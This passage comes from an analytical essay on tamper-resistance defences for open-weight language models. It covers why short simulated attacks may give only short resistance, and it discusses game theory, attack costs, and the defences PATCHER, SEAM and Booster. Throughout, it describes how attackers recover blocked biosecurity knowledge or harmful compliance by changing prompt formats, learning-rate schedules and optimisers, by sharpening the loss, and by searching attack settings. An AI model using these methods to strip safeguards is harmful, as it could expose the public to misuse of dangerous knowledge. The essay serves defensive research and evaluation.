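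Nobody seems to have made that comparison for TAR. It would require a model that never learned the blocked biology, for instance because its developer filtered the subject out of the pre-training data. If the same retain-set training left that model near 25%, the recovery seen by Qi and colleagues would have to come from uncovering knowledge that was still in the TAR model.

### Knowledge that a new prompt can reach

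The first public version of TAR's biosecurity model scored close to chance in the benchmark's standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's ordinary chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers. The score rose above 45%. They did no further training, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

The weakness came from a mistake in the data. The retain set contained a good deal of forget-set material, so the defender had been training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was meant to lose. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a second version, which no longer had this weakness, but the retain-set attack succeeded on it. I therefore think the training clearly hid the knowledge in the first model and very probably did so in the second. The main reason for doubt is the biology in the retain set.

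Removing knowledge from a model isn't strictly necessary for safety. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be enough, and an attacker who needs more effort is worse off whether or not the model still holds the knowledge. But a defence that leaves the knowledge in place has to block every way of reaching it, including those that don't involve fine-tuning. In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning were still brittle against training-free changes to prompts and internal representations.

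## Why short simulations may teach short resistance

A defence that leaves the blocked knowledge in the weights can only delay an attacker, so it matters how much delay the defender can expect from simulating short attacks. Exact results exist for very simple loss functions, and toy calculations show what could happen in larger models, but no theorem gives the answer for a language model. Applying these results or calculations to TAR is conjecture, although some experiments help to test it.

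### An attack in one dimension

Suppose a model has a single weight, which lies at a distance x from the value the attacker wants. Let the attacker's loss be ½hx², where h is the curvature. As in the earlier example of overshooting, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, so after T steps it is

x_T = (1 − ηh)ᵀ · x₀

This result is exact. If ηh is 0.01, every step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so 53% remains after 64 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it falls to 28% of its starting value after 64 steps and to about two billionths of it after 1,000. A defender who simulated 64 steps would see the attack cover less than half the distance and might think the defence was working.

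The formula can also be used to extrapolate from a simulated result. If a fraction r of the distance remains after K steps, then r^(T/K) remains after T steps. Suppose K is 64 and the attack runs for 1,000 steps. If 90% of the distance remains after the simulation, 19% remains after the attack, but if 99% remains after the simulation, 85% remains after the attack. A defence that almost stops the simulated attack should therefore last much longer than one that only slows it. But it is hard for the defender to tell 99% from 90% in a short, noisy simulation.

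### What it takes to resist a longer attack

A defense can resist more steps by making the attacker start further away. If the attack succeeds once the distance falls below d, the starting distance has to be at least d/(1 − ηh)ᵀ, which grows exponentially with T. With ηh at 0.01, withstanding 64 steps requires a starting distance of about 1.9d, 1,000 steps about 23,000d, and 5,000 steps about 7 × 10²¹d. The growth is exponential because the gradient is proportional to the distance, so an attacker who starts further away also takes larger steps.

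The defender can also lower the curvature. If h is about 1/(ηT), 37% of the distance remains after T steps, so resisting 1,000 steps requires a curvature about 16 times lower than resisting 64. But the attacker chooses the learning rate η, and in one dimension, setting it to 1/h reaches the optimum in a single step, however flat the loss is. Flatness therefore helps the defender only if something prevents the attacker from raising the learning rate. In a model with many weights, the sharpest direction can limit the learning rate, because training diverges along any direction where ηh exceeds 2. The defender therefore needs very uneven curvature, with the attacker's goal lying along a flat direction.

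Finally, the starting point could lie in another basin, a region from which gradient descent leads to a different minimum. This could stop an attack of any length rather than delay it. The formula doesn't cover this case because a quadratic loss has only one basin. Rosati and colleagues think high-loss minima are too rare and too hard to find for a defender to rely on them.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

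On a quadratic loss with a stable learning rate, gradient descent lowers the loss most at the first step and less with every later one, so the loss can't stay flat and then fall. Yet SOPHON's accuracy curves showed a similar delay, staying at chance for thousands of iterations before most of the ability came back.

A network with just two weights can produce this pattern. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the attacker wants the product ab to be 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Both weights start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each weight's gradient is about as small as the other weight, so both weights grow by about 1% per step. After 64 steps, the loss has fallen by less than 0.001%. After 500 steps it has fallen by about 4%, and after 1,000 it is almost zero.

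So the loss can stay flat throughout a simulated attack, and for several times as long afterwards, even though nothing has blocked the attacker. This toy network isn't a model of TAR. Deep networks also differ from the quadratic in that their curvature changes as the weights move, their gradients are noisy, and a large first step can damage them. Some of these differences could make resistance last longer than the quadratic predicts.

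### Small gradients and adaptive optimisers

The plateau in the two-weight network comes entirely from small gradients, and an adaptive optimiser would remove most of it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so it would move the weights from 0.001 to 1 in roughly 100 steps at the same learning rate of 0.01.

If a defence makes every gradient 100 times smaller, plain gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps, but Adam needs hardly any more. A defence that only shrinks gradients could therefore look very strong against plain gradient descent and do almost nothing against Adam. However, Adam can't compensate for gradients well below the tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that it adds to the number it divides by. It also can't compensate if the defence shrinks the useful part of the gradient but not the random variation between batches, because it then divides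 by the size of that variation.

Rosati and colleagues also attacked TAR with Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimisers that account for the shape of the loss. In its most successful setting, Sophia raised the biosecurity score to 62% in 86 steps, compared with 26 steps for the undefended model. Muon left the score at about 30%, and AdaHessian made every run diverge. They conclude that Sophia and AdaHessian are very effective against earlier defences, but only Sophia was against TAR. TAR must therefore do more than shrink gradients uniformly.

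### How far the weights can move

Because Adam normalises the gradient, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight can move at most about 0.0013 in 64 steps, 0.02 in 1,000 and 0.1 in 5,000. A defender who simulates only short attacks therefore tests a small neighbourhood of the starting weights, which a longer attack can leave. A weight moves less than these limits when its gradient keeps changing sign. If the signs were random, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so an attack of 1,000 steps would move a weight about four times as far as one of 64 steps, instead of 16 times.

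Under Adam, with steps of constant size, a start 16 times further away takes about 16 times as many steps to overcome. The exponential requirement applies to plain gradient descent on a quadratic and doesn't necessarily hold for fine-tuning.

How far an attack could move the weights doesn't by itself explain whether it succeeded in these experiments. In Rosati and colleagues' retest of TAR, the knowledge had returned at the three middle learning rates by the time the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps reached about 0.0006, less than half of the 0.0013 that a 64-step attack could cover at the rate above. In the 1,000-step attack that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted, the same product reached 0.02 and the loss was still on its plateau. The two groups used different versions of Llama, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters more than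 how far they could have moved. An attack can succeed within the distance that the simulations covered if it follows a path they didn't include.

### What the first-order shortcut ignores

TAR takes the gradient at the end of a simulated attack and applies it unchanged to the starting weights. This first-order approximation also becomes less accurate as the attack gets longer.

In the quadratic example, moving the start of the attack by one unit moves the end by (1 − ηh)ᵀ units, but the shortcut assumes the end moves by a full unit. With ηh at 0.01, the shortcut overstates the influence of the start by a factor of 1.9 after 64 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

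The defender can't correct the error by rescaling the update, because the error varies with the curvature in each direction. When ηh is 0.1, only 0.1% of a change to the starting point survives 64 steps, while 94% survives when ηh is 0.001. The shortcut treats both changes as equally useful, so part of each update goes into changes that the attack will erase. With longer simulated attacks, this happens in more directions, so increasing K could help less than the added compute suggests.

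The factor of 23,000 doesn't apply directly to TAR, because TAR's simulated attacks use AdamW. While an optimiser takes steps of constant size, moving the start moves the end by the same amount, so the shortcut is accurate. Once the weight reaches the optimum, the start has little influence on the end, and the shortcut overstates that influence. In the two-weight network, small differences between starts grow during the plateau, so the shortcut would understate the start's influence.

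### Short-horizon bias

Researchers who try to make training faster have met a related problem. They often tune the learning rate by simulating training runs, but can usually simulate only a few hundred steps. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that learning rates tuned this way work well at first and badly later.

They began with a 1,000-dimensional quadratic loss whose curvature was very uneven. At each step, the optimiser received the gradient for a slightly misplaced minimum, which imitates the randomness of training on small batches. They compared a greedy schedule, which always minimised the expected loss after the next step, with one optimised for the loss after 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with an expected loss of 63.86 and the optimised one with 4.25. Even the best fixed settings beat the greedy schedule,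 ending at 42.19.

The greedy schedule cut the learning rate almost immediately. This lowered the loss at once by reducing random movement along sharp directions, but left the steps too small to make progress along flat ones. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. Wu and colleagues proved that for gradient descent without momentum, the greedy choice is optimal if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. It is also optimal on a quadratic without noise. The bias in their model requires both noise and uneven curvature, and neural network training normally has both.

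Wu and colleagues then tuned schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using simulated runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. In 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned on 100-step runs gave a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned on 20,000-step runs. The differences in classification error were much smaller. They expected that any objective that doesn't correct for the bias would probably fail in runs much longer than those used for tuning.

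Their result applies to a defender in one respect, which is that a choice that looks best after K steps can be a poor one after T steps. The factor of 1,000 isn't an estimate of TAR's error, because a defender wants learning to be slow and controls only the starting weights, not the attacker's learning rate. Suppose a defender can choose between two starting points on a quadratic loss. From one, the attacker has to move along a sharp direction, where ηh is 0.02, and from the other along a flat direction, where ηh is 0.001. The table gives the attacker's loss.

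| Direction the attacker must follow | At release | After 64 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

A defender who simulates 64 steps will choose to block the sharp direction, which offers no protection against 1,000 steps. This version of the bias requires only uneven curvature, not noise. None of these studies measured which directions TAR's training blocks, so it is unknown whether TAR makes such choices.

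### Optimisers that run past their training length

Some researchers train small neural networks to replace hand-designed optimisers such as Adam. These learned optimisers learn from simulated training runs of limited length and then have to work in longer ones, so they offer some evidence of how far behaviour learned in short runs extends.

Early results were mixed. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a learned optimiser that sometimes did worse than the best standard ones, particularly in much longer runs. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) drew the lengths of its training runs from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that a few were very long. A defender could try the same with simulated attacks, since TAR's never exceed K. The optimiser in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) was trained on runs of 10,000 steps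 and stayed stable for 100,000, but never fully minimised the training loss.

Later optimisers also differed in how well they handled runs longer than those they were trained on. The one in *VeLO* (2022) was trained mostly on runs of 200 to 20,000 steps. In runs of up to 100,000 steps, it did well on some tasks but became unstable on others. *Celo2* (2026) reports strong results on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, over 50,000 steps, which was 25 times the length of its training runs (a T/K of 25). Its optimiser uses a fixed rule to normalise the updates to each weight matrix, which may explain part of this success.

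*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) explains why later steps tend to go wrong. Small errors accumulate over a run, so failures come late, but every practice run starts from the beginning. The optimiser therefore keeps practising early steps that it already handles well. Huang and colleagues let some runs resume from a state saved where an earlier run had stopped improving. Resuming often made training unstable, so they also had the learned optimiser imitate a standard one at first. The combination improved results in long runs, including for Celo2.

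TAR's simulated attacks also always start at step zero, so resuming some of them from a later step might help. But I expect resistance to extend to longer runs less reliably than a learned optimiser's behaviour does. Practice on late steps can directly improve what a learned optimiser does there, because it acts at every step. The defender acts only once, before the attack begins, so it has to influence step 1,000 through the starting weights alone.

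### Making fine-tuning slow on purpose

Recent theoretical work tries to design slow fine-tuning directly, instead of hoping that short simulations will produce it. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number, κ, which is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, and a suitable fixed learning rate, the squared distance to the optimum after T steps is at most

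(1 − 1/κ)ᵀ

times its initial value. With a κ of 100, this limit is 53% after 64 steps. To keep it at about 37% after T steps, κ has to be about as large as T.

Zheng and colleagues analyse linear models, with an attacker who trains only a final linear layer. They show that a defender's success in this setting depends on how the harmful and permitted data differ. If both vary along the same directions in the same order, no model can make the harmful task badly conditioned while keeping the permitted one well conditioned. This could be a problem for biology, where dangerous and harmless material overlap. The method also remained effective in tests on deep image networks, but the theory doesn't cover those.

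In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in this argument. The formula gives an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a limit that falls slowly doesn't prove that the attacker is slow. Even if κ is a million, an attacker whose start differs from the optimum only along the sharpest direction can reach it in one step. Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the attacker's remaining loss. It is high only if κ is large and the gradients stay small along the attack, and it weakens as the attack gets longer. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. Language model fine-tuning meets neither assumption.

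Their defence, BECON, discourages any fall in the harmful loss after one simulated gradient step and uses rough estimates of curvature to increase κ. They tested it on Llama-2-7B against attackers who trained low-rank adapters with AdamW on harmful instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
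|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON almost completely withstood five passes, but after 100 it was only about two points better than TAR. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. The results come from single runs, and RepNoise's 15.7% after 20 passes came from a lucky one, since two other seeds gave 44.4% and 36.9%.

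It is also unclear how much the condition number contributes. In tests where a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the curvature terms alone reduced harmful replies from 36.3% to 12.5% on one task, close to the full method's 11.2%. On another task, they reduced harmful replies only from 23.9% to 20.1%, while the full method reached 3.7%. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the condition number rose during training, but only for one small part of a much smaller model.

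Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo defences like SpecDef, which raise curvature, by adding layers to the model. If the protected weight matrices stretch their inputs by a factor of up to M, adding layers in proportion to k reduces this to M^(1/k). A factor of a billion falls to about 180 when k is 4, so the defender has to raise M enormously to make the attacker add modestly more layers. On a small model with every layer protected, undoing the defence took about four to ten times as many parameters, depending on M.

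This theorem doesn't directly cover TAR. Rosati and colleagues compared the weight matrices of several defended models with those of the original model, and found that the defences, including TAR, had hardly changed how strongly the matrices stretch their inputs. They suspect that these defences instead make the loss flat along the directions the attacker needs, while other directions stay sharp enough to limit the learning rate.

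To test this, they made the loss of the defended models moderately sharper without changing the models' outputs, then repeated an attack that most of the defences had withstood for 510 steps. After the change, RMU's biosecurity score passed 60% in 23 steps. TAR's average score reached 51% after about 70 steps, up from 30% after 510, although at least one run diverged. The undefended model also learned about five times faster, so part of the effect is a general speed-up. But RMU's model learned more than 20 times faster, which supports the idea that its resistance came from flat directions. The TAR results also support this idea, but more weakly, because its runs varied so much.

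## Why moving last favours the attacker

Rosati and colleagues could sharpen the loss of the defended models because they had the weights and a theory of how the defences worked. Anyone who attacks an open-weight model has the same opportunity, because the developer publishes a fixed set of weights that the attacker can study before choosing an attack.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. According to *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017), models of cybersecurity often make the defender the leader. The leader should work out the follower's best reply to each possible move, and then choose the move whose best reply does the least harm. Tamirisa and colleagues assume the same order of play, since they want the model to stay safe "after the adversary's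 move". But TAR's training objective is an average over simulated attacks, whereas an attacker would look for the most effective attack.

### The average attack and the worst one

Let s(θ, a) be the post-attack accuracy when an attacker uses attack a on weights θ. TAR in effect looks for weights that make s low on average over its training attacks. (Strictly, it uses a loss that stands in for s.) Security depends on a different quantity,

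max s(θ, a), over every attack a that costs no more than B

where B is the attacker's budget. A defence can do better on the average and worse on the maximum, as in this invented example with scores in per cent.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 26 | 26 | 65 | 39 | 65 |
| Defence B | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

A developer who chooses by average score releases A, and the attacker then uses attack 3 and scores 65%. If the developer instead plans for the attacker's best response, they release B and hold the attacker to 50%. If the attacker had to commit first, the developer could answer attacks 1 and 2 with A and attack 3 with B, and the attacker would score at most 40%. Moving last therefore gains the attacker 10 points here, and a developer who optimises the average gives them another 15.

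The developer's position is worse if the simulated attacks don't include attack 3. The average for A is then 26%, and the developer can't see the 65% in the training results. TAR's biosecurity model had this problem with adapter attacks, because all six of its simulated attacks updated every weight. Training against the worst of the six instead of their average wouldn't have helped, since that attack also updated every weight. The developer would need to train against the worst of all the attacks that an attacker has the resources to run, and nobody can list those.

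Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, met this problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring each test image by the attack that did best on it. This is fair when attackers can tell which attempt worked, as they usually can when a model either refuses a request or answers it. It would be unfair on multiple-choice questions, because the attacker wouldn't know which attacked model to believe. If ten attacked models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. For WMDP, which is multiple-choice, the score of the best single attacked model is therefore the better measure.

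### A shift that somebody chooses

Most distribution shift is accidental. A medical classifier may be given scans from an unfamiliar machine, for example, and the more of them it gets, the more its average accuracy falls. A defence that fails against 1% of attacks works 99% of the time if attacks arrive at random. But an attacker who searches for a successful attack will find one after 100 tries on average, and sooner if they can use what they know about the model to narrow the search.

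Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains from a small search over attack settings. They tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. One of their attacks involved no fine-tuning and had 96 possible settings for the model they used. On one set of harmful requests, a randomly chosen setting got past SEAM 4% of the time. When they first tried the settings on separate requests and kept the best one, it succeeded 84% of the time. The figures for TAR were 13% and 30%. Averaging over settings would therefore have made SEAM look stronger than TAR.

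An attacker can also use knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one designed with that knowledge after the defence is completely specified. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that defending against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence "is not hard", and is worth testing only as a sanity check. It also treats an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one as a warning sign, because the tester has probably chosen the wrong adaptive attack.

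Most of the attacks in TAR's evaluation weren't adaptive in this sense. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of them during early experiments, before the final defence existed, and added others that broke intermediate versions. Qi and colleagues' gentler start was adaptive, because they designed it after seeing how the defended model's loss behaved under attack.

### Fixes and the attacks that followed

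TAR has gone through several rounds of attack and repair. Tamirisa and colleagues patched early versions against the mixed attack, and replaced the first public biosecurity model after Qi and colleagues got past it with a different prompt format. An attack with the gentler schedule then defeated the replacement.

Kuo and colleagues then trained their own refusal models with TAR and SEAM and attacked them without fine-tuning, using two methods that need no gradients. The table shows, for two sets of harmful requests, the percentage that succeeded before and after the stronger attack.

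| Model | First set, before | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 |

These figures count a request as successful if any of the 96 settings worked, so they describe a persistent attacker. TAR did quite well under these conditions, blocking far more requests than SEAM even though it had never trained against this kind of attack. This version of TAR was also weaker than the original, with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps. Still, an attack that takes much less compute than fine-tuning raised the success rate from 4% to 62% on the second set. Kuo and colleagues built a patch that includes this attack in the training. They report that it lowers success rates by 10% to 20%, so many of the requests would still get through.

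Each fix also makes earlier tests out of date. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an adaptive attack has to account for any change to the defence, and it compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developer patches the model again in response to the result, that attack has become part of development and can no longer serve as the test.

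### The developer gets one move

In the research literature, defenders can respond to a new attack, but once a developer has published weights, a response doesn't reach the copies people already have. TAR is a small-scale example. Its second biosecurity model fixed the prompt weakness, but anyone who had downloaded the first could go on using it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised defence stays compromised, so they describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures.

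The attacker, by contrast, can fail any number of times. Nobody sees the failed runs, and they leave the original weights intact, so the attacker can always start again from a fresh copy. Even an attack that works only occasionally can be repeated with little effort until it succeeds, as the earlier results with different seeds showed. An attacker can also wait for someone else to publish a better method. A defence therefore has to withstand both the attacks known on release day and any that researchers and hobbyists invent while the model is still worth attacking.

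An attack needs to succeed only once, because the attacker can publish the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If breaking a defence takes $10,000 of skilled work and computing, and 1,000 people then download the altered model, the attack costs an average of $10 per person, and most of those people need no skill.

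*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes the same difference for image models. Its defence supports a tool that people use to protect their pictures from AI editing. An attacker can try to remove the protection from each picture, but this takes work every time and loses some image quality. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to ignore the protection needs to do so only once and can then use that model on any number of pictures.

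### What each side pays

TAR trained for 750 outer steps with 64 simulated attack steps in each, or 48,000 simulated steps in total. The resulting biosecurity model resists some attacks of about 500 steps, so the defender simulated about 96 steps for each step in those attacks.

These numbers are easier to judge in dollars. Qi and colleagues estimated that 1,000 steps of a full-parameter attack, at the batch size TAR simulated, take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. If a data-centre GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the costs are roughly as follows.

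| | Steps | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of the length TAR claims to resist | 500 | 19 minutes | $1 |
| Attack ten times as long | 5,000 | 3 hours | $9 |
| All of TAR's simulated attacks | 48,000 | 30 hours | $90 |

An attacker with eight GPUs would finish the longer attack in under half an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly judge that even thousands of attack steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.

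The table slightly understates the defender's computation because it leaves out measuring the tamper-resistance loss during the simulated attacks. Even so, pre-training Llama-3-8B took about 17,000 times as much computation as those attacks, so a developer could easily simulate far more. We can therefore conclude little from the ratio of 96 to 1 alone. A company would gladly spend many times what its defence costs each attacker if that cost were enough to deter them.

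Raising the attack from 500 steps to 5,000 costs the attacker about $8 more. Under the two power laws considered earlier for how resistance grows with simulation length, the defender would need 480,000 or 4.8 million simulated steps to match that, at a cost of roughly $900 or $9,000. The defender could still afford this, but the model would gain resistance only to longer versions of attacks like the simulated ones. Attacks that use adapters, other schedules or no fine-tuning would each need their own simulations, while the attacker has to pay for only one attack.

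Simulating longer attacks doesn't necessarily increase training time proportionally. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, simulating five attack steps instead of three made each pass through the data take about a third longer, because part of the work doesn't depend on the length of the attack. The paper's full tamper-resistance training took 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

For the developer, the larger price is probably the loss of general ability, which every legitimate user bears whether or not anyone attacks.

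### Limits on skill and effort

The argument so far assumes a knowledgeable and persistent attacker, which many attackers are not. Inspecting a loss curve and designing a schedule around it is routine for a machine learning researcher but not for most people who might misuse a model. Searching for a successful attack takes time as well as computing power, and failed runs can discourage an attacker who doesn't know whether any attack will work.

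The value of a defence that stops most attackers depends on the harm. If the danger is casual misuse by very many people, such a defence reduces the harm, provided that nobody distributes a version of the model with the safeguards removed. If a single competent group could cause a catastrophe, stopping the average attacker is not enough. Biological weapons, the subject of TAR's best-known experiments, are the standard example of this second kind of harm.

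Qi and colleagues make a related distinction between average-case safety, where an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident, and worst-case security, where the developer wants to stop any adversary. Rosati and colleagues likewise separate a safety regime from a security regime. They think slowing down fine-tuning is worthwhile in the safety regime, where it prevents accidental misuse and may help a developer show that it acted responsibly. Their theorem about a knowledgeable attacker counts against the defence only in the security regime, because nobody in the safety regime is looking for the layers that would undo it.

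### Claims with limits

A developer can also state exactly which attacks a defence covers. Qi and colleagues say that a claim about fine-tuning should specify details such as the number of steps, the data, the learning rate, the warmup and whether adapters are allowed. A developer who hasn't thoroughly tested the full range of these settings should limit the claim to the part they tested.

Comparing tamper-resistant models to burglary-resistant safes is an honest way to describe their limits, but a less good guide to how useful they are. A safe rated to resist attack for 15 minutes is valuable in a building where an alarm brings a guard within ten. Nobody interrupts an attacker who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so resistance up to a fixed number of training steps protects people only if attackers have some reason to stop there.

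Attackers don't have to stop at the step limits that researchers use. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that studies of harmful full-parameter fine-tuning typically use at most 250 steps, and calls the assumption of a limited number of steps a widely adopted standard. Step counts are also hard to compare across studies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares earlier studies by the longest attack each one ran, but cautions that their models, batch sizes and text lengths all differ, and that some of the attacks ran for much longer than they needed to succeed. A limit in dollars or total computation would give a better idea of who could carry out the attack.

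A limit on the attacker's data might be more realistic than one on training steps, because good text on a dangerous subject is harder to get than a few hours of computing. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether getting data is a real bottleneck. It apparently wasn't much of a bottleneck for TAR, since text from the retain set was enough for the attack.

Some exclusions are easier to justify. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could use a significant fraction of the pre-training compute, because they could train their own model. Rosati and colleagues leave out training from scratch and distillation (training a new model to copy the released one's outputs). *Beyond User-Side Defenses* excludes training a replacement on the model's outputs because no defence in the weights could prevent it, even in principle. That fairly describes the method's limits, but anyone who can pay for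 the attack can still carry it out.

### Dearer than the alternatives

A defence that can be broken still succeeds if breaking it takes more resources than the attacker's next-best option. Henderson and colleagues set this standard when they described task blocking.

If an attacker's only alternative were to pre-train a model like Llama-3-8B, a defence would have to withstand about 800 million steps of full-parameter fine-tuning before the alternative took less computation. *Token Buncher* gives a lower threshold. Its harmful fine-tuning runs took between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours, while instruction-tuning a standard open model, which teaches it to follow requests, took 500 to 2,560. By those figures, a defence would have to make the attack take at least 270 times as much computation before an attacker would rather do the instruction-tuning. In Rosati and colleagues' retest, TAR multiplied the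 number of attack steps by two or three compared with ordinary unlearning.

An attacker's easiest alternative to breaking a defence is usually to use another model. Anyone who wants the knowledge that TAR blocked can download the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the TAR models demonstrate a method but don't prevent anyone from getting that knowledge. A defence can deter attackers in practice only if the developer never releases an undefended version and no rival has published an undefended model that is about as capable.

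This condition could also work in the defender's favour. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a defended model were the most capable open-weight model, its defence would need to hold only until an undefended one caught up, because attackers would then have no reason to attack it. Holding for some months is a much more modest goal than permanent resistance, but it is still far longer than an attack that takes three hours.

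## Later defences and standard tests

Since TAR, some defenders have simulated longer attacks, while others simulate a single step or none and try to shape the gradients an attacker will follow. Outside testers have also begun to run the same attacks on many defences.

### Simulating hundreds of steps

PATCHER, the defence introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), protects refusals and has a much longer training horizon than TAR. TAR needs a new simulated attack for every outer step, so longer attacks make every update more expensive. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps and records how far it moved the weights, a difference written δ. It then reuses δ for 1,000 defence steps, each of which lowers

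½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe replies to harmful requests. The first term is low if the model still refuses after the attack's change to its weights. Training repeats this 15 times, for a total of 4,500 simulated attack steps. That is less than a tenth of TAR's total, although each attack is nearly five times as long.

A theorem in the same paper concerns the error in the defender's gradient. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

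η · [ M₋ · T + M₊ · G · (T − K) ]

where M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's loss, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Raising K to T removes the second term. The first term comes from the first-order shortcut, which PATCHER shares with TAR, and it grows with the length of the attack however long the simulations are. The formula is also only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

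The experiments are better evidence that a longer horizon helps. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PATCHER resisted poorly with K at 50 and improved quickly as K rose to 300, but gained little beyond that. The suggested explanation is that the simulated attacks use different data from the test attacks, so the two diverge as they get longer. If so, a defender can't extend resistance indefinitely by adding steps to the same simulated attack.

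The default test attack lasted 2,000 steps (a T/K of about 7), and a fifth of its examples were harmful. Afterwards, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. TAR did worst, at 91%, but its training used only 250 outer steps instead of the usual 750. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the compliance rates were 56% for PATCHER, 91% for ordinary safety training and 81% for TAR's official release.

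PATCHER was much weaker against attacks that differed from its simulations in other ways. When the attacker used one unfamiliar harmful dataset, 71% of the same requests succeeded, compared with 76% after ordinary safety training. The average success rate was 4% when the attacker used the Muon optimiser but 45% with RMSProp. It rose above 60% when the attacker used adapters with a raised learning rate.

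The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on which language model judges the replies. By the main judge's scores, harmful requests succeeded 51% of the time on average with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. Four other judges gave averages of 14% to 22% for ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% for PATCHER. PATCHER's average was lower with each of these four judges too, but by 3 to 6 points instead of 30.

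### One simulated step, or none

Most recent defences look fewer training steps ahead than TAR does. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two groups. Anchoring defences try to stop harmful training from working, as TAR does. Self-destruction defences let it work but try to make it ruin the model.

Booster, an anchoring defence, simulates one harmful gradient step and penalises the fall in harmful loss that follows. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

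SEAM, the best-known self-destructive method, simulates no attack. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, SEAM compares the gradient on harmful replies, g_h, with the gradient on harmless ones, g_b, and trains the model to lower their cosine similarity:

cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

At −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a small step of plain gradient descent on harmful text raises the harmless loss, making the model worse at useful tasks as it becomes more harmful. This holds only near the released weights. The objective doesn't measure whether the gradients still oppose each other after an attacker has taken 100 steps, so SEAM accounts for no more attack steps than a defence with a K of 1.

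SDD, another self-destructive method, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. This is meant to ensure that an attack that removes this behaviour also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

| Defence | Steps simulated (K) | Longest fine-tuning test | Model sizes | Outside retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 64 | 5,000 steps, by its developers | 1B to 8B | Several; resistance to some attacks for hundreds of steps |
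| PATCHER | 300 or 500 | At least 2,000 steps, by its developers | 1.5B to 8B | None known |
| Booster | 1 | 3,375 steps, by outsiders | 1.5B to 8B | Little lasting resistance |
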